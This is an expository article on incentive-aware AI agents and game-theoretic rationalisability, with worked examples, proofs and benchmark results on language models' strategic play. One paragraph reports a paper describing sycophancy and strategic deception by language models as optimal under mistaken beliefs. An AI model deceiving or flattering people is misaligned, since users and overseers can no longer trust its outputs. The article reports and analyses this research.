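# Incentive-aware AI agents and rationalisable behaviour in multi-agent settings

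## What it means for an AI agent to be incentive-aware and to play rationalisably

An incentive-aware AI agent is a program that represents what other agents stand to gain or lose from their choices, and uses this to predict or influence what they do. The other agents may be people, firms or programs. Auction bidders, negotiating assistants and ride-hailing platforms all operate in settings where the outcome of one party's choice depends on what others choose for their own reasons. Game theory, the mathematical study of such settings, has a minimum standard for sensible behaviour called rationalisability. An agent meets it when each of its actions is the best available given some belief about what the others will do, and that belief assumes the others meet the same standard.

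The phrase that joins the two ideas comes from the computer scientist Jibang Wu. NYU Shanghai's faculty page, *Jibang Wu*, lists building "incentive-aware AI agents with strategic intelligence and rationalizable behaviors" as one of Wu's research aims. Strategic intelligence is the ability to form beliefs about other agents, work out what those beliefs imply, and choose well given them. The term also appears in the name of the lab where Wu earned a doctorate, Strategic Intelligence for Machine Agents (SIGMA), which Haifeng Xu directs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds Xu, describes the lab's subject simply as multi-agent AI in its profile *Haifeng Xu*. The University of Chicago, where the lab is based, emphasises non-cooperative settings, in which each agent decides for itself and nothing binds the agents to an agreement.

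### Strategic alignment and value alignment

In the dissertation *Towards a Theory of Strategic Alignment*, Wu (2025) places this aim within a larger one, strategic alignment, which Wu contrasts with value alignment. AI researchers commonly use "value alignment" to mean getting a system's objectives to match human values. Strategic alignment, a term Wu adapts from business management, means getting a system's behaviour to fit the various interests of the many parties it deals with well enough that the outcome is good for them collectively. The difference matters because those parties respond to the system. For example, shoppers skip items that they suspect a seller has paid to promote, gig workers turn down orders that look bad for them, and applicants hide information that would count against them. A system can fail even when it pursues exactly the objective its designers chose, because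 people it depends on have incentives that the designers left out.

One of Wu's examples shows what an agent can gain by representing those incentives. A ride-hailing platform wants drivers to accept long trips. One third of its riders always tip, and the rest tip on 10% of trips. Drivers accept a long trip only if the chance of a tip is at least 50%. If the platform reveals each rider's type, drivers accept the generous third and refuse everyone else. If it reveals nothing, the chance of a tip is 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 10% = 40%, and drivers refuse every long trip. Suppose instead that the platform shows the message "≥ 50% chance of tips" for every generous rider and for a random half of the others. Half of the riders with the message are then generous, so their average chance of tipping is 55%. The message is therefore true, drivers accept these trips, and two thirds of the riders get a car.

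The same example shows that incentive awareness does not by itself produce strategic alignment. If a driver's payoff from a trip is the chance of a tip minus the 50 percentage points needed to break even, the driver gains 50 points on a third of requests under full disclosure, or about 17 per request. Under the partial message, the driver gains 5 points on two thirds of requests, or about 3 per request. More riders travel under the partial message, but the driver loses most of the surplus because the platform knows exactly how small a gain will keep the driver willing to accept trips.

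Adoption also faces a commercial obstacle. In the University of Chicago interview *PhD student Jibang Wu*, Wu described recommendation systems that promote whatever gets activity, without representing what users or creators want, and end in echo chambers. Wu said the companies had shown no interest in the alternative algorithms, which would require rebuilding much of their existing architecture, and that weak competition and regulation gave them little reason to do so.

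### Payoffs, beliefs and dominated actions

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that agent. We write $u_n(a_n, a_{-n})$ for the payoff of agent $n$ when it takes action $a_n$ and the others take the actions $a_{-n}$. An agent may also randomise over its actions, which is called playing a mixed strategy.

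An agent usually has to choose without knowing what the others will do. Its belief $\mu$ is a probability distribution over their actions, and a best response is an action that maximises its expected payoff under that belief:

$$a_n \in \arg\max_{a}\; u_n(a, \mu).$$

Some actions are bad under every belief. An action $a_n$ is dominated if some strategy $x_n$, possibly a mixed one, does better whatever the others do:

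$$u_n(x_n, a_{-n}) > u_n(a_n, a_{-n}) \quad \text{for every } a_{-n}.$$

A mixed strategy can dominate an action even when no single action does. Suppose an opponent will go left or right, and an agent has three actions. The first yields 3 against left and 0 against right, the second yields 0 against left and 3 against right, and the third always yields 1. Neither of the first two beats the third in both cases, but tossing a coin between them does, because it yields 1.5 on average whichever way the opponent goes. The third action is therefore dominated, and no belief about the opponent could make it the best choice.

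When agents discard their dominated actions, other actions may become dominated in the smaller game. For example, an action that was worth taking only against an opponent's dominated action becomes dominated once the opponent's action is removed. Iterated elimination removes dominated actions in rounds until none remain. The number of rounds is the game's elimination length.

Rationalisability, which the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed independently in 1984, is defined through beliefs. A rationalisable action is a best response to a belief that gives weight only to the others' rationalisable actions. This definition looks circular, but it can be stated precisely. An action is rationalisable if it belongs to one of a group of sets, one for each agent, in which every action is a best response to some belief confined to the other agents' sets. In a finite game, these are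 exactly the actions that survive iterated elimination, because an action is never a best response exactly when it is dominated. With three or more agents, this equivalence holds if an agent may believe that the others' choices are correlated, and Wu adopts that version. Rationalisability assumes that everyone is rational, knows that everyone is, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### The market for used cars

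The standard illustration is a model of the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. In *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, Wu, Xu and Yao (2022) use a version in which cars are of high, medium or low quality, in equal proportions. A buyer values them at $1000, $500 and $0, while an owner values keeping them at $800, $400 and $0. Owners know the quality of their own car, but buyers cannot tell.

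If everyone could see quality, all high- and medium-quality cars would be sold. Each sale would give the buyer and seller a combined gain of 200 dollars for a high-quality car and 100 dollars for a medium-quality one. When quality is hidden, all of these gains are lost, one step at a time.

| Step | Who reasons | Cars on offer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | High, medium, low | The average car is worth (1000 + 500 + 0)/3 = 500, so reject prices above 500 |
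| 2 | Owner of a high-quality car | High, medium, low | Keeping the car is worth 800, so withdraw |
| 3 | Buyer | Medium, low | The average car is worth (500 + 0)/2 = 250, so reject prices above 250 |
| 4 | Owner of a medium-quality car | Medium, low | Keeping the car is worth 400, so withdraw |
| 5 | Buyer | Low | The car is worth 0, so reject any price above 0 |

Only worthless cars trade. The buyer can work this out by asking, at each price, which owners would still want to sell, but loses money by stopping too early. Someone who knows the average quality of cars in the country but ignores sellers' incentives might pay 500 dollars. At that price only medium- and low-quality cars are for sale, worth 250 dollars on average, so the buyer loses an average of 250 dollars per purchase. Someone who reasons one step further and pays 250 dollars gets only low-quality cars, which are worthless,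 and still loses 250 dollars per purchase.

The example in the table assumes that the buyer expects a representative mix of the cars still in the market. Strict elimination allows any belief about who lists a car, including the belief that only the best cars are for sale, which can make a price well above 500 dollars sensible. In the formal version in Wu's dissertation, each seller pays a small cost to list a car, and the buyer starts by discarding only prices above what the owner of the best remaining car would accept, since a higher price buys the same cars for more money. With the numbers above, that removes prices over 800 dollars. The owner of a high-quality car can now at best break even on the sale and would lose the listing cost, so that owner leaves. Prices over 400 dollars go next, then the owners of medium cars, and so on down. The market still collapses, this time completely,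 with no seller listing a car. With $N$ sellers of different quality, and a listing cost no larger than the gap between neighbouring qualities, the elimination length is at least $2N - 1$, which is 99 rounds for 50 sellers. Whether agents who learn only from their own noisy payoffs can get through so many rounds in reasonable time is a separate, hard problem.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

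An agent can play rationalisably even if its beliefs are wrong. In matching pennies, two agents each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Showing heads is rationalisable for the matcher because it may expect the opponent to show heads. The opponent would do so if it expected the matcher to show tails, which the matcher would do if it expected tails from the opponent, and so on indefinitely. Every other action in the game is rationalisable by the same reasoning, yet at least one agent will have wrongly predicted the other's choice.

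A Nash equilibrium removes this slack. It is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the others' actual strategies:

$$u_n(x_n, x_{-n}) \ge u_n(a'_n, x_{-n}) \quad \text{for every agent } n \text{ and action } a'_n.$$

In matching pennies the only one has both agents choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

A correlated equilibrium allows for a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that recommends an action to each agent. It is a distribution $\pi$ over joint actions in which no agent gains by departing from its recommendation:

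$$\sum_{a_{-n}} \pi(a_n, a_{-n})\,\big[u_n(a'_n, a_{-n}) - u_n(a_n, a_{-n})\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } n, a_n, a'_n.$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. An agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action:

$$\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\big[u_n(a'_n, a_{-n}) - u_n(a)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } n, a'_n.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Any action that an agent plays with positive probability in a correlated equilibrium is rationalisable. If iterated elimination leaves a single action for each agent, that combination of actions is the game's only Nash equilibrium and its only correlated equilibrium.

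Coarse correlated equilibria come with no such assurance. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. The first driver can also stop and pay a fine, which costs that driver 1 whatever happens and leaves the other with 0. A signal sends both drivers left 45% of the time and both right 45% of the time. In the remaining 10%, it tells the first driver to pay the fine while the second goes left. The first driver averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by following the signal, compared with 0.55 by always going left and 0.45 by always going right. The driver therefore prefers to follow the signal, even though this means paying the fine one time in ten, when driving on either side would always be better. This matters for AI agents because the most common guarantees for learning algorithms ensure only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

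### Knowing, reasoning and acting

The phrase "incentive-aware agents with rationalisable behaviour" covers three abilities: knowing what others stand to gain, reasoning from that to what they will do, and acting on the conclusion. The used-car buyer can lack any one of them. A buyer who reasons correctly but wrongly thinks that owners of high-quality cars would accept 450 dollars will offer 450, expecting owners of all three kinds of car to sell. This buyer expects to gain 50 but loses 200. A buyer who knows what those owners would accept but never considers who would sell at 500 loses 250. A third buyer might correctly conclude that no positive price is safe and still bid 500.

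Language models have shown something very like that last failure, which sounds far-fetched in a person. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had several open models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that repeated one action throughout. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted the opponent's next action 96.8% of the time, but its own play fell 0.97 points per round short of the best possible, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. Choosing at random would fall short by 1.0, and playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have reduced the shortfall to about 0.05. Riemer and colleagues call the predictive skill literal theory of mind and the adaptive skill functional theory of mind, and argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind.

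Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current systems, but newer work has also found a gap between answering questions about others and using the answers. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark in which two or more agents must coordinate in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, seven models averaged 45% on questions about what the other agents believed, and none could complete the tasks reliably across repeated attempts. In single attempts, a Gemini Pro model had the highest score on the belief questions, 63.3%, but scored only 6.7% on the tasks. Some of that difference surely reflects other difficulties in the tasks, since an agent can understand its partner perfectly and still fail to carry out a long sequence of steps.

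Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, avoided that ambiguity by training linear classifiers to read facts about the game, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card, from the internal activations of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In four of five tests, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. Choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, but writing those beliefs into the prompt did not consistently help. A classifier can also find information that the network doesn't use, so "belief" may be too strong a word for what was decoded.

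A stronger model may have a different weakness. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in a game between a hider and a seeker. When the experimenters supplied a correct belief about the opponent, the share of audited decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. The model could act on a correct belief but had trouble forming one. The games differ too much for a direct comparison with the open models, but the two results together are a good reason to test the two abilities separately, since a single score for play would not show which one had failed.

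An agent can also play well without modelling its opponent's incentives. In the rock, paper, scissors experiment, a simple program that kept a table of estimated rewards for its own actions, with no representation of the opponent's payoffs, fell short by only 0.08 points per round and beat every language model. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they take the skill to be adapting, by whatever means. But it makes good results against a familiar opponent poor evidence of incentive awareness. A better test is to change the opponent's payoffs. If owners of high-quality cars suddenly have to move abroad and will take 450 dollars, a buyer who understands incentives can offer 450 the same day and expect to gain 50 on average. A buyer who relies on past sales has no reason to try this, because they have no record of a good car selling at that price.

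### Rationalisable actions and invented justifications

In game theory, whether an action is rationalisable depends on the actions available and everyone's payoffs, and anyone who knows these can check it without asking the agent for its reasons. This is unrelated to the everyday sense of rationalising, which is making up a respectable reason for something one has already done. A buyer who offers 900 dollars for a used car may explain the decision eloquently, but the offer is still not rationalisable. It makes sense only if owners of medium and worthless cars turn down 900 dollars, and no rational owner would. A program with a fixed rule never to pay anything for a used car does make a rationalisable offer, even though it doesn't reason about sellers at all.

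The distinction matters in practice for language models because they produce explanations on request. Riemer and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's explanation of its choice can be compelling yet have very little to do with how the model reached it. An explanation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model reasoned from incentives, and no evidence about whether the action survives elimination.

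An action can also pass the test without being good. In rock, paper, scissors all three actions are rationalisable, so Llama 2 met the standard in every round even though it played almost at random and ignored its own forecasts. The belief that justifies an action can also be coherent but false. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception in language models as "mathematically rationalizable behaviors" that follow from a mistaken model of the world. The paper uses the word more loosely than Bernheim and Pearce did, for choices that are optimal given the agent's false beliefs. On that account, penalising the behaviour would do little while the mistaken model remains. Similarly, scolding the buyer who offers 450 dollars would help less than telling that buyer what the cars are worth to their owners.

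## What agents can conclude from each other's rationality

An agent that knows everyone's payoffs and knows that the others are rational still has to work out what they will do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that rationality alone does not imply that they will play a Nash equilibrium, which was the usual answer in economics. Because agents choose without seeing one another's choices, rationality can require each of them to hold consistent beliefs and choose well given those beliefs, but it cannot require the beliefs to be right. In Bernheim's view, repetition does not help, because agents who know they will meet again are playing one larger game, in which the same question arises. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what anyone can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information,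 and arrived at the same concept, rationalisability.

Bernheim assumes that each agent assigns probabilities to the others' choices and maximises its expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. So if Ann expects Bob to take some action, she must be able to explain it by a belief he could hold about what she will do. She must then be able to explain that belief by what Bob could think she believes, and so on without end. An action is rationalisable if some such chain of beliefs never runs into a contradiction, whereas for any other action every chain does so after finitely many steps.

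### Why an action that is never a best response must be dominated

Nobody can check every step in an endless chain of beliefs about each other's rationality. Iterated elimination replaces the chain with a finite procedure. It works because an action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some strategy dominates it.

If a strategy does better than an action against everything the others might do, it also does better on average, whatever probabilities the agent assigns, so the action is never a best response. It is more surprising that every action that is never a best response is dominated, because a different alternative may beat it under each belief, while dominance requires a single strategy that beats it against everything the others might do. An example in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (Long, 2024) shows how to get from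 the different alternatives to a single strategy.

| Agent's action | Payoff if the opponent goes left | Payoff if the opponent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 |
| Down | 3 | 3 |

If the agent thinks the opponent will go left with probability $q$, it expects $6q$ from up, $5 - 3q$ from middle and 3 from down. Up beats down whenever $q$ is above 1/2, and middle beats down whenever $q$ is below 2/3. At least one of these conditions holds for every $q$, so down is never the best choice. Neither up nor middle dominates down on its own, but playing up one third of the time and middle two thirds of the time does, because it gives an average of 10/3 whichever way the opponent goes.

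Such a mixture always exists. Pearce proved this with the minimax theorem, John von Neumann's result on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Take an action $a$ that is never a best response, and let

$$g(x, \mu) = u_n(x, \mu) - u_n(a, \mu)$$

be what agent $n$ gains by playing the mixed strategy $x$ instead of $a$ when its belief is $\mu$. Now imagine that the agent picks $x$ to make $g$ large, while an adversary picks $\mu$ to make it small.

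1. Under every belief some alternative beats $a$, so $\max_x g(x,\mu)$ is always positive. It varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of beliefs, so its smallest value is positive too.
2. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first:

$$\max_x \min_\mu g(x,\mu) = \min_\mu \max_x g(x,\mu) > 0.$$

3. Some single strategy $x$ therefore has a positive gain against every belief, including each belief that is certain of what the others will do. That is the definition of dominance.

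Long also shows that, in a game between two agents, the dominating mixture never needs more actions than the opponent has. If an agent has ten actions and its opponent has four, some mixture of at most four actions is enough.

A computer can look for the mixture by linear programming, a standard and fast method for optimising under linear constraints. It maximises a margin $\varepsilon$ such that the mixture beats $a$ by at least $\varepsilon$ against every combination of the others' actions, and $a$ is dominated if the maximum margin is positive. This takes little computation with one opponent, but the number of combinations multiplies with each further opponent, so ten opponents with ten actions each give ten billion constraints. The calculation also needs the payoffs, which a learning agent may not have.

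### Correlated beliefs about several opponents

In step 2 of the proof, the adversary may choose any probability distribution over the others' joint actions. This causes no problem with one opponent, but with two or more it allows beliefs in which the opponents' choices are correlated. Bernheim rejected such beliefs as nonsensical, arguing that separate agents choose independently, and Pearce also required independence in the original definition. If beliefs must be independent, the proof fails, because the minimax theorem requires the average of any two beliefs in the set to be in the set too, and averaging two independent beliefs usually gives a correlated one.

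*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) gives a game in which this matters. One agent chooses up or down, a second chooses left or right, and a third chooses A, B or C. The third agent's payoffs are as follows.

| Third agent's action | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

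If the third agent thinks the others are equally likely to play up and left or down and right, B is the best response, because it yields 0.7 while A and C yield 0.5 each. This changes if the agent must treat the two choices as independent. If $p$ is the probability of up, A yields $p$ and C yields $1-p$. B yields 0.7 only when the second agent's choice fits the first's, so its expected yield is at most 0.7 times the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and A or C is always better. B is therefore never a best response to an independent belief. But no mixture dominates B, since a mixture of A and C would need to put more than 70% on each of them.

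If the third agent plays B, the first two want to match each other. Otherwise, up is best for the first and left is best for the second, whatever the other does. If agents must treat the others' choices as independent, B is eliminated, then down and right, and only up, left and A survive. If correlated beliefs are allowed, all seven actions are rationalisable.

A player can reasonably expect opponents' actions to be correlated even when the opponents do not coordinate. In his *14.126 Lecture Notes on Rationalizability*, Yildiz (2010) describes someone who does not know whether two drivers both come from England or both from France. Each driver decides alone, but the observer should expect both to keep left or both to keep right. Brandenburger and Dekel think that assuming independence suits a laboratory, where the experimenter puts the players in separate rooms and controls every signal they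 could share, and that allowing correlation suits settings with common influences that the game-theoretic model leaves out. Software agents built on the same underlying AI model belong in the second group, so someone who does not know how that AI model behaves should expect the agents' errors to be correlated.

### Common belief in rationality

Economists use a model of possible states of the world to state exactly what follows when everyone believes in everyone's rationality. Each state specifies what every agent does, what it knows and what it believes about the others. An agent is rational in a state if its action is a best response to what it believes in that state. If all agents are rational in every state, then every agent is certain that all agents are rational, certain that every agent is certain of this, and so on.

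Matching pennies needs only four states. Each agent knows its own choice and is certain, rightly or wrongly, of the other's.

| State | Matcher shows | Matcher expects | Opponent shows | Opponent expects | Who is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Opponent |
| 2 | Heads | Heads | Tails | Heads | Matcher |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Heads | Tails | Matcher |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Opponent |

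Both agents are rational in all four states, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet all four outcomes occur. Each agent is certain that it will win, and in every state one of them is wrong. Someone who knows the payoffs and that rationality is common knowledge can't rule out any outcome of this game. To predict anything, an incentive-aware agent would need other information, such as a record of its opponent's past play.

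The same construction works for any finite game. It has one state for each combination of rationalisable actions, and each agent holds a belief that supports its action. Conversely, if every agent is rational in every state of a model, each action an agent plays in some state is a best response to a belief that the others play only actions they also play in some state. Each such action is rationalisable by definition. The rationalisable actions are therefore exactly those that common belief in rationality permits. Yildiz credits the formal proof to Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang, who published it in 1988.

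Brandenburger and Dekel found that the rationalisable actions are exactly those that agents can take in a certain kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each agent, and every agent wants to follow any recommendation it might receive. The agents may disagree about how likely the mediator is to make each set of recommendations, whereas in a correlated equilibrium they start from the same probabilities, or a common prior.

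In matching pennies, the theory makes no prediction unless the agents share a common prior. If they do, the probabilities they assign to winning must average out to their true chances, which add up to 1, so they cannot both be certain of winning. The prediction is then the game's only correlated equilibrium, which gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter. Two AI agents with different training data have no obvious reason to share a prior, so the assumption would need a defence in each case.

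### What Nash equilibrium needs in addition

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that two agents' beliefs about each other's actions, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium if each agent knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes it will do. Suppose Ann and Bob meet these conditions. Ann knows Bob's belief about her action and knows that he is rational, so she expects him to choose only best responses to that belief. Bob reasons the same way about Ann. Each belief therefore puts weight only on best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

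The equilibrium here is in the agents' beliefs. Ann may show heads and Bob tails, as long as each thinks the other is equally likely to show either. Common knowledge of rationality is not needed, but having to know what the other agent is thinking is a demanding condition. The conditions are stronger with three or more agents, because Ann and Bob might disagree about what Carol will do. In that case, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's beliefs about the others' actions.

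People sometimes know what others expect. Bernheim accepts that agents who talk beforehand and agree on a Nash equilibrium will probably keep to it, because none of them gains by departing alone. Without such talk, agents may still share a sense of the obvious choice, but what seems obvious depends on who they are. Bernheim takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, the native has no obvious place to go.

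A Nash equilibrium can give agents less than they would average by playing other rationalisable actions. In one of Bernheim's games, the only Nash equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 3. If both agents instead use other rationalisable actions to try to outguess each other, and each succeeds half the time, each averages 3.5.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Theorists disagreed about how much an agent's beliefs should depend on its opponents' rationality even before the term "rationalisability" was introduced. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that games pose no special problem for someone who reasons with subjective probabilities. In their view, an agent should form beliefs about its opponents based on its evidence and judgement, then maximise its expected payoff. It need not assume that they will play an equilibrium, or even that they will respond sensibly to their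 incentives.

John Harsanyi, one of the founders of the theory of games with incomplete information, replied that this discards the most useful thing the agent knows, which is that its opponent is rational. A rational opponent's choice depends on what it expects the agent to do, and that expectation depends on the agent's own reasoning. Harsanyi held that the agent must derive its probabilities by solving this joint problem, because taking them from elsewhere ignores the mutual dependence that makes the situation a game.

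The philosopher Robert Stalnaker takes a view similar to Kadane and Larkey's. He treats other agents' acts, like natural disasters, as "just facts about an uncertain world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). Hedoin finds it rather unclear what the Bayesian approach implies for games, and suggests basing the common prior on agents' recognition that they reason alike.

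Suppose an opponent in matching pennies has shown heads in 70% of past rounds, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A matcher who follows Kadane and Larkey's advice shows heads and expects to gain 0.4 per round. A matcher who instead takes its beliefs from the game's only Nash equilibrium expects heads and tails equally often, so it expects the same payoff from either action and has no reason to favour heads. The opposite danger arises in the used-car market, where a buyer who relies on past sales goes wrong once the sellers' incentives change.

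Bernheim's two premises let agents hold any subjective beliefs, as Kadane and Larkey wanted, provided that the beliefs respect everyone's rationality, as Harsanyi wanted. How much freedom this leaves depends on the game. In matching pennies the matcher may believe anything, while in the used-car market elimination leaves one outcome. The two sides still disagree about how to treat evidence that an opponent is not rational. An agent that always assumes that its opponents' play is rationalisable cannot use such evidence, and artificial agents will often provide it, because they can be very good at one task and make elementary mistakes in the next.

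### Uncertainty about payoffs

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. If they do not, an agent needs beliefs about the payoffs, about what the others believe about the payoffs, about what they believe about others' beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi represented each complete set of such beliefs with a label called a type. Elimination then runs separately for each type. An action survives a round if it is a best response to some belief that agrees with the type's beliefs about payoffs and other types, and under which each other type uses only actions that survived the previous round. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris introduced this version in 2007 as interim correlated rationalisability.

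Here, "correlated" also means that an agent may think the others' actions are related to the unknown payoffs. Yildiz illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose $a$, $b$ or staying out. There are two equally likely states, and neither agent can see which one holds. In one state they succeed by choosing the same letter, and in the other by choosing different letters. An agent that enters gets 1 if they succeed and −10 otherwise, while staying out gives 0. An agent that treats the state and the other's choice as unrelated expects at best (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 from entering, so it stays out.

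But suppose each agent privately sees a plus or a minus, and the signs agree exactly when the letters should agree. One sign alone carries no information about the state, so seeing it doesn't change an agent's beliefs about payoffs or about the other's beliefs. If both choose $a$ on a plus and $b$ on a minus, however, they succeed every time. A modeller who knows only what the agents believe about payoffs can't rule out such hidden signals, so interim correlated rationalisability permits all three actions.

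### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how much can depend on beliefs many levels up. In the version that Yildiz uses, two agents each decide whether to attack. An agent that stays put gets 0, and one that attacks gets $\theta$ if the other also attacks and $\theta - 1$ if it attacks alone. Suppose everyone knows that $\theta$ is 0.4. An agent then gets 0.4 from a joint attack and −0.6 from attacking alone, so attacking is worthwhile if it thinks the other will attack with probability at least 60%. Staying put is better if it thinks the probability is lower, so both actions are rationalisable.

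Now let $\theta$ be 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and let only the first agent see which. If it is 0.4, the first agent's computer sends a message to the second agent's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost. Each agent sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, then decides.

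| What the agent has seen | What it thinks is 2/3 likely | Most it can expect from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: $\theta$ is −0.4 | | −0.4 |
| Second agent: no message | $\theta$ is −0.4, so the first agent stays put | 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8 |
| First agent: sent one message, no reply | The message got lost, so the second agent stays put | 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ −0.27 |
| Second agent: one message, no answer to its reply | The reply got lost, so the first agent stays put | ≈ −0.27 |

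The last calculation repeats for every longer exchange. After fifty messages, both agents know that an attack would be worthwhile, each knows that the other knows, and so on for more levels than a person could keep track of, but staying put is still their only rationalisable action.

A more reliable network does not help. If only 1% of messages get lost, at least ten messages arrive in nine out of ten cases where an attack would pay. But an agent that has had no answer to its last message still cannot tell whether that message or the answer got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.3%, because an answer can get lost only if one was sent. The other agent will therefore attack with a probability of at most 49.7%, below the 60% required, and an attack loses about 0.10 on average.

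Yildiz then changes the alternative to $\theta = 0.4$ from −0.4 to 1.2. An agent that sees 1.2 attacks whatever the other does. When half the messages get lost, the reasoning now reaches the opposite conclusion, that attacking is the only rationalisable action for everyone. After fifty messages an outsider could hardly tell the two situations apart, because in both of them the agents know that $\theta$ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

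In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that this holds generally. If an action is rationalisable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then there is another type with almost the same beliefs, up to any chosen level, for which that action is the only rationalisable one. It remains the only one after any small enough further change in beliefs. The proof assumes that every action is dominant under some conceivable payoffs, as attacking is when $\theta$ is 1.2.

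The theorem implies that only predictions that hold for every rationalisable action are safe. A theory that selects one rationalisable action over another, for instance by assuming that agents coordinate on the better equilibrium, relies on beliefs at levels that no finite amount of testing can reach. However, the theorem does not establish how common the beliefs that undermine such a theory are, and they matter only to agents who reason that far. An agent that stops after two or three steps of reasoning, as in the level-k models of the next section, may well attack after a couple of messages, and do better as a result if the other agent also stops early.

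### Restricting what agents may believe

Rationalisability often permits too many choices, and the obvious remedy is to restrict beliefs further. Bernheim discusses a game suggested by Mark Machina in which two people each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is the only choice that makes sense, since it can't lose. But naming a million is also rationalisable, because someone who is certain that the opponent will name a larger number expects to win with it.

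A rational player who is cautious, in the sense of giving every number the opponent might name at least some small probability, will name 1. But a player who is certain that the opponent is rational and cautious is also certain that the opponent will name 1, and so is no longer cautious, because the other numbers now get no probability. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* concludes more generally that such refinements are inconsistent with common certainty, and that caution and rationality can at best be almost certain.

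Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi proposed a more flexible method, Δ-rationalisability. The modeller uses information from outside the game, such as past data or how a market works, to list the beliefs that agents might hold. An action then survives elimination only if it is a best response to one of those beliefs. One such restriction on beliefs is the assumption that a used-car buyer expects a representative mix of the cars still on offer.

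A restriction on beliefs can also be impossible to maintain. Suppose everyone assumes that the matcher in matching pennies expects the opponent to show heads with a probability of at least 60%. The matcher will then show heads, and the opponent, anticipating this, will show tails. But the matcher can anticipate that too, and being certain of tails is incompatible with putting at least 60% on heads, so no behaviour is consistent with both the restriction and the players' reasoning. A designer faces much the same problem after building a fixed expectation about opponents into an agent and letting the opponents find out about it.

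### Agents who observe some of the others

On the reading above, Nash equilibrium requires agents to know a great deal about one another, while rationalisability assumes no knowledge of anyone's strategy. Real situations often lie in between. A firm may know its supplier's pricing rule but not its competitor's. FayazBakhsh and Fazli (2026) model this in *Who Observes Whom* with a network in which a link from one agent to another means that the first sees the second's strategy, including the probabilities if the strategy is mixed. In one interpretation they offer, agents play through randomised programs that others can audit. Every agent must be able to justify its strategy by a belief that fits everything it sees, and everyone knows the network. The result is correlated rationalisability with no links and Nash equilibrium with all links. Adding a link never enlarges the set of predictions.

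A single link already has a large effect, mostly on the observed agent. If the matcher can see the opponent's strategy, an opponent who plans to show heads knows that the matcher will show heads too and win. Any strategy that favours one side fails for the same reason, so the opponent must choose each side half the time. FayazBakhsh and Fazli prove that in any two-agent game with one such link, the observed agent must play a strategy from some Nash equilibrium. The observer may play any best response to it. In one of their examples, the observed agent's payoff can be anything from 2/3 to 7/3, depending on which best response the observer chooses.

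The link also changes how hard the game is to solve. Without links, a program can find a rationalisable combination of actions in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the size of the game. With even one link, finding a prediction is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game, for which no polynomial-time method is known.

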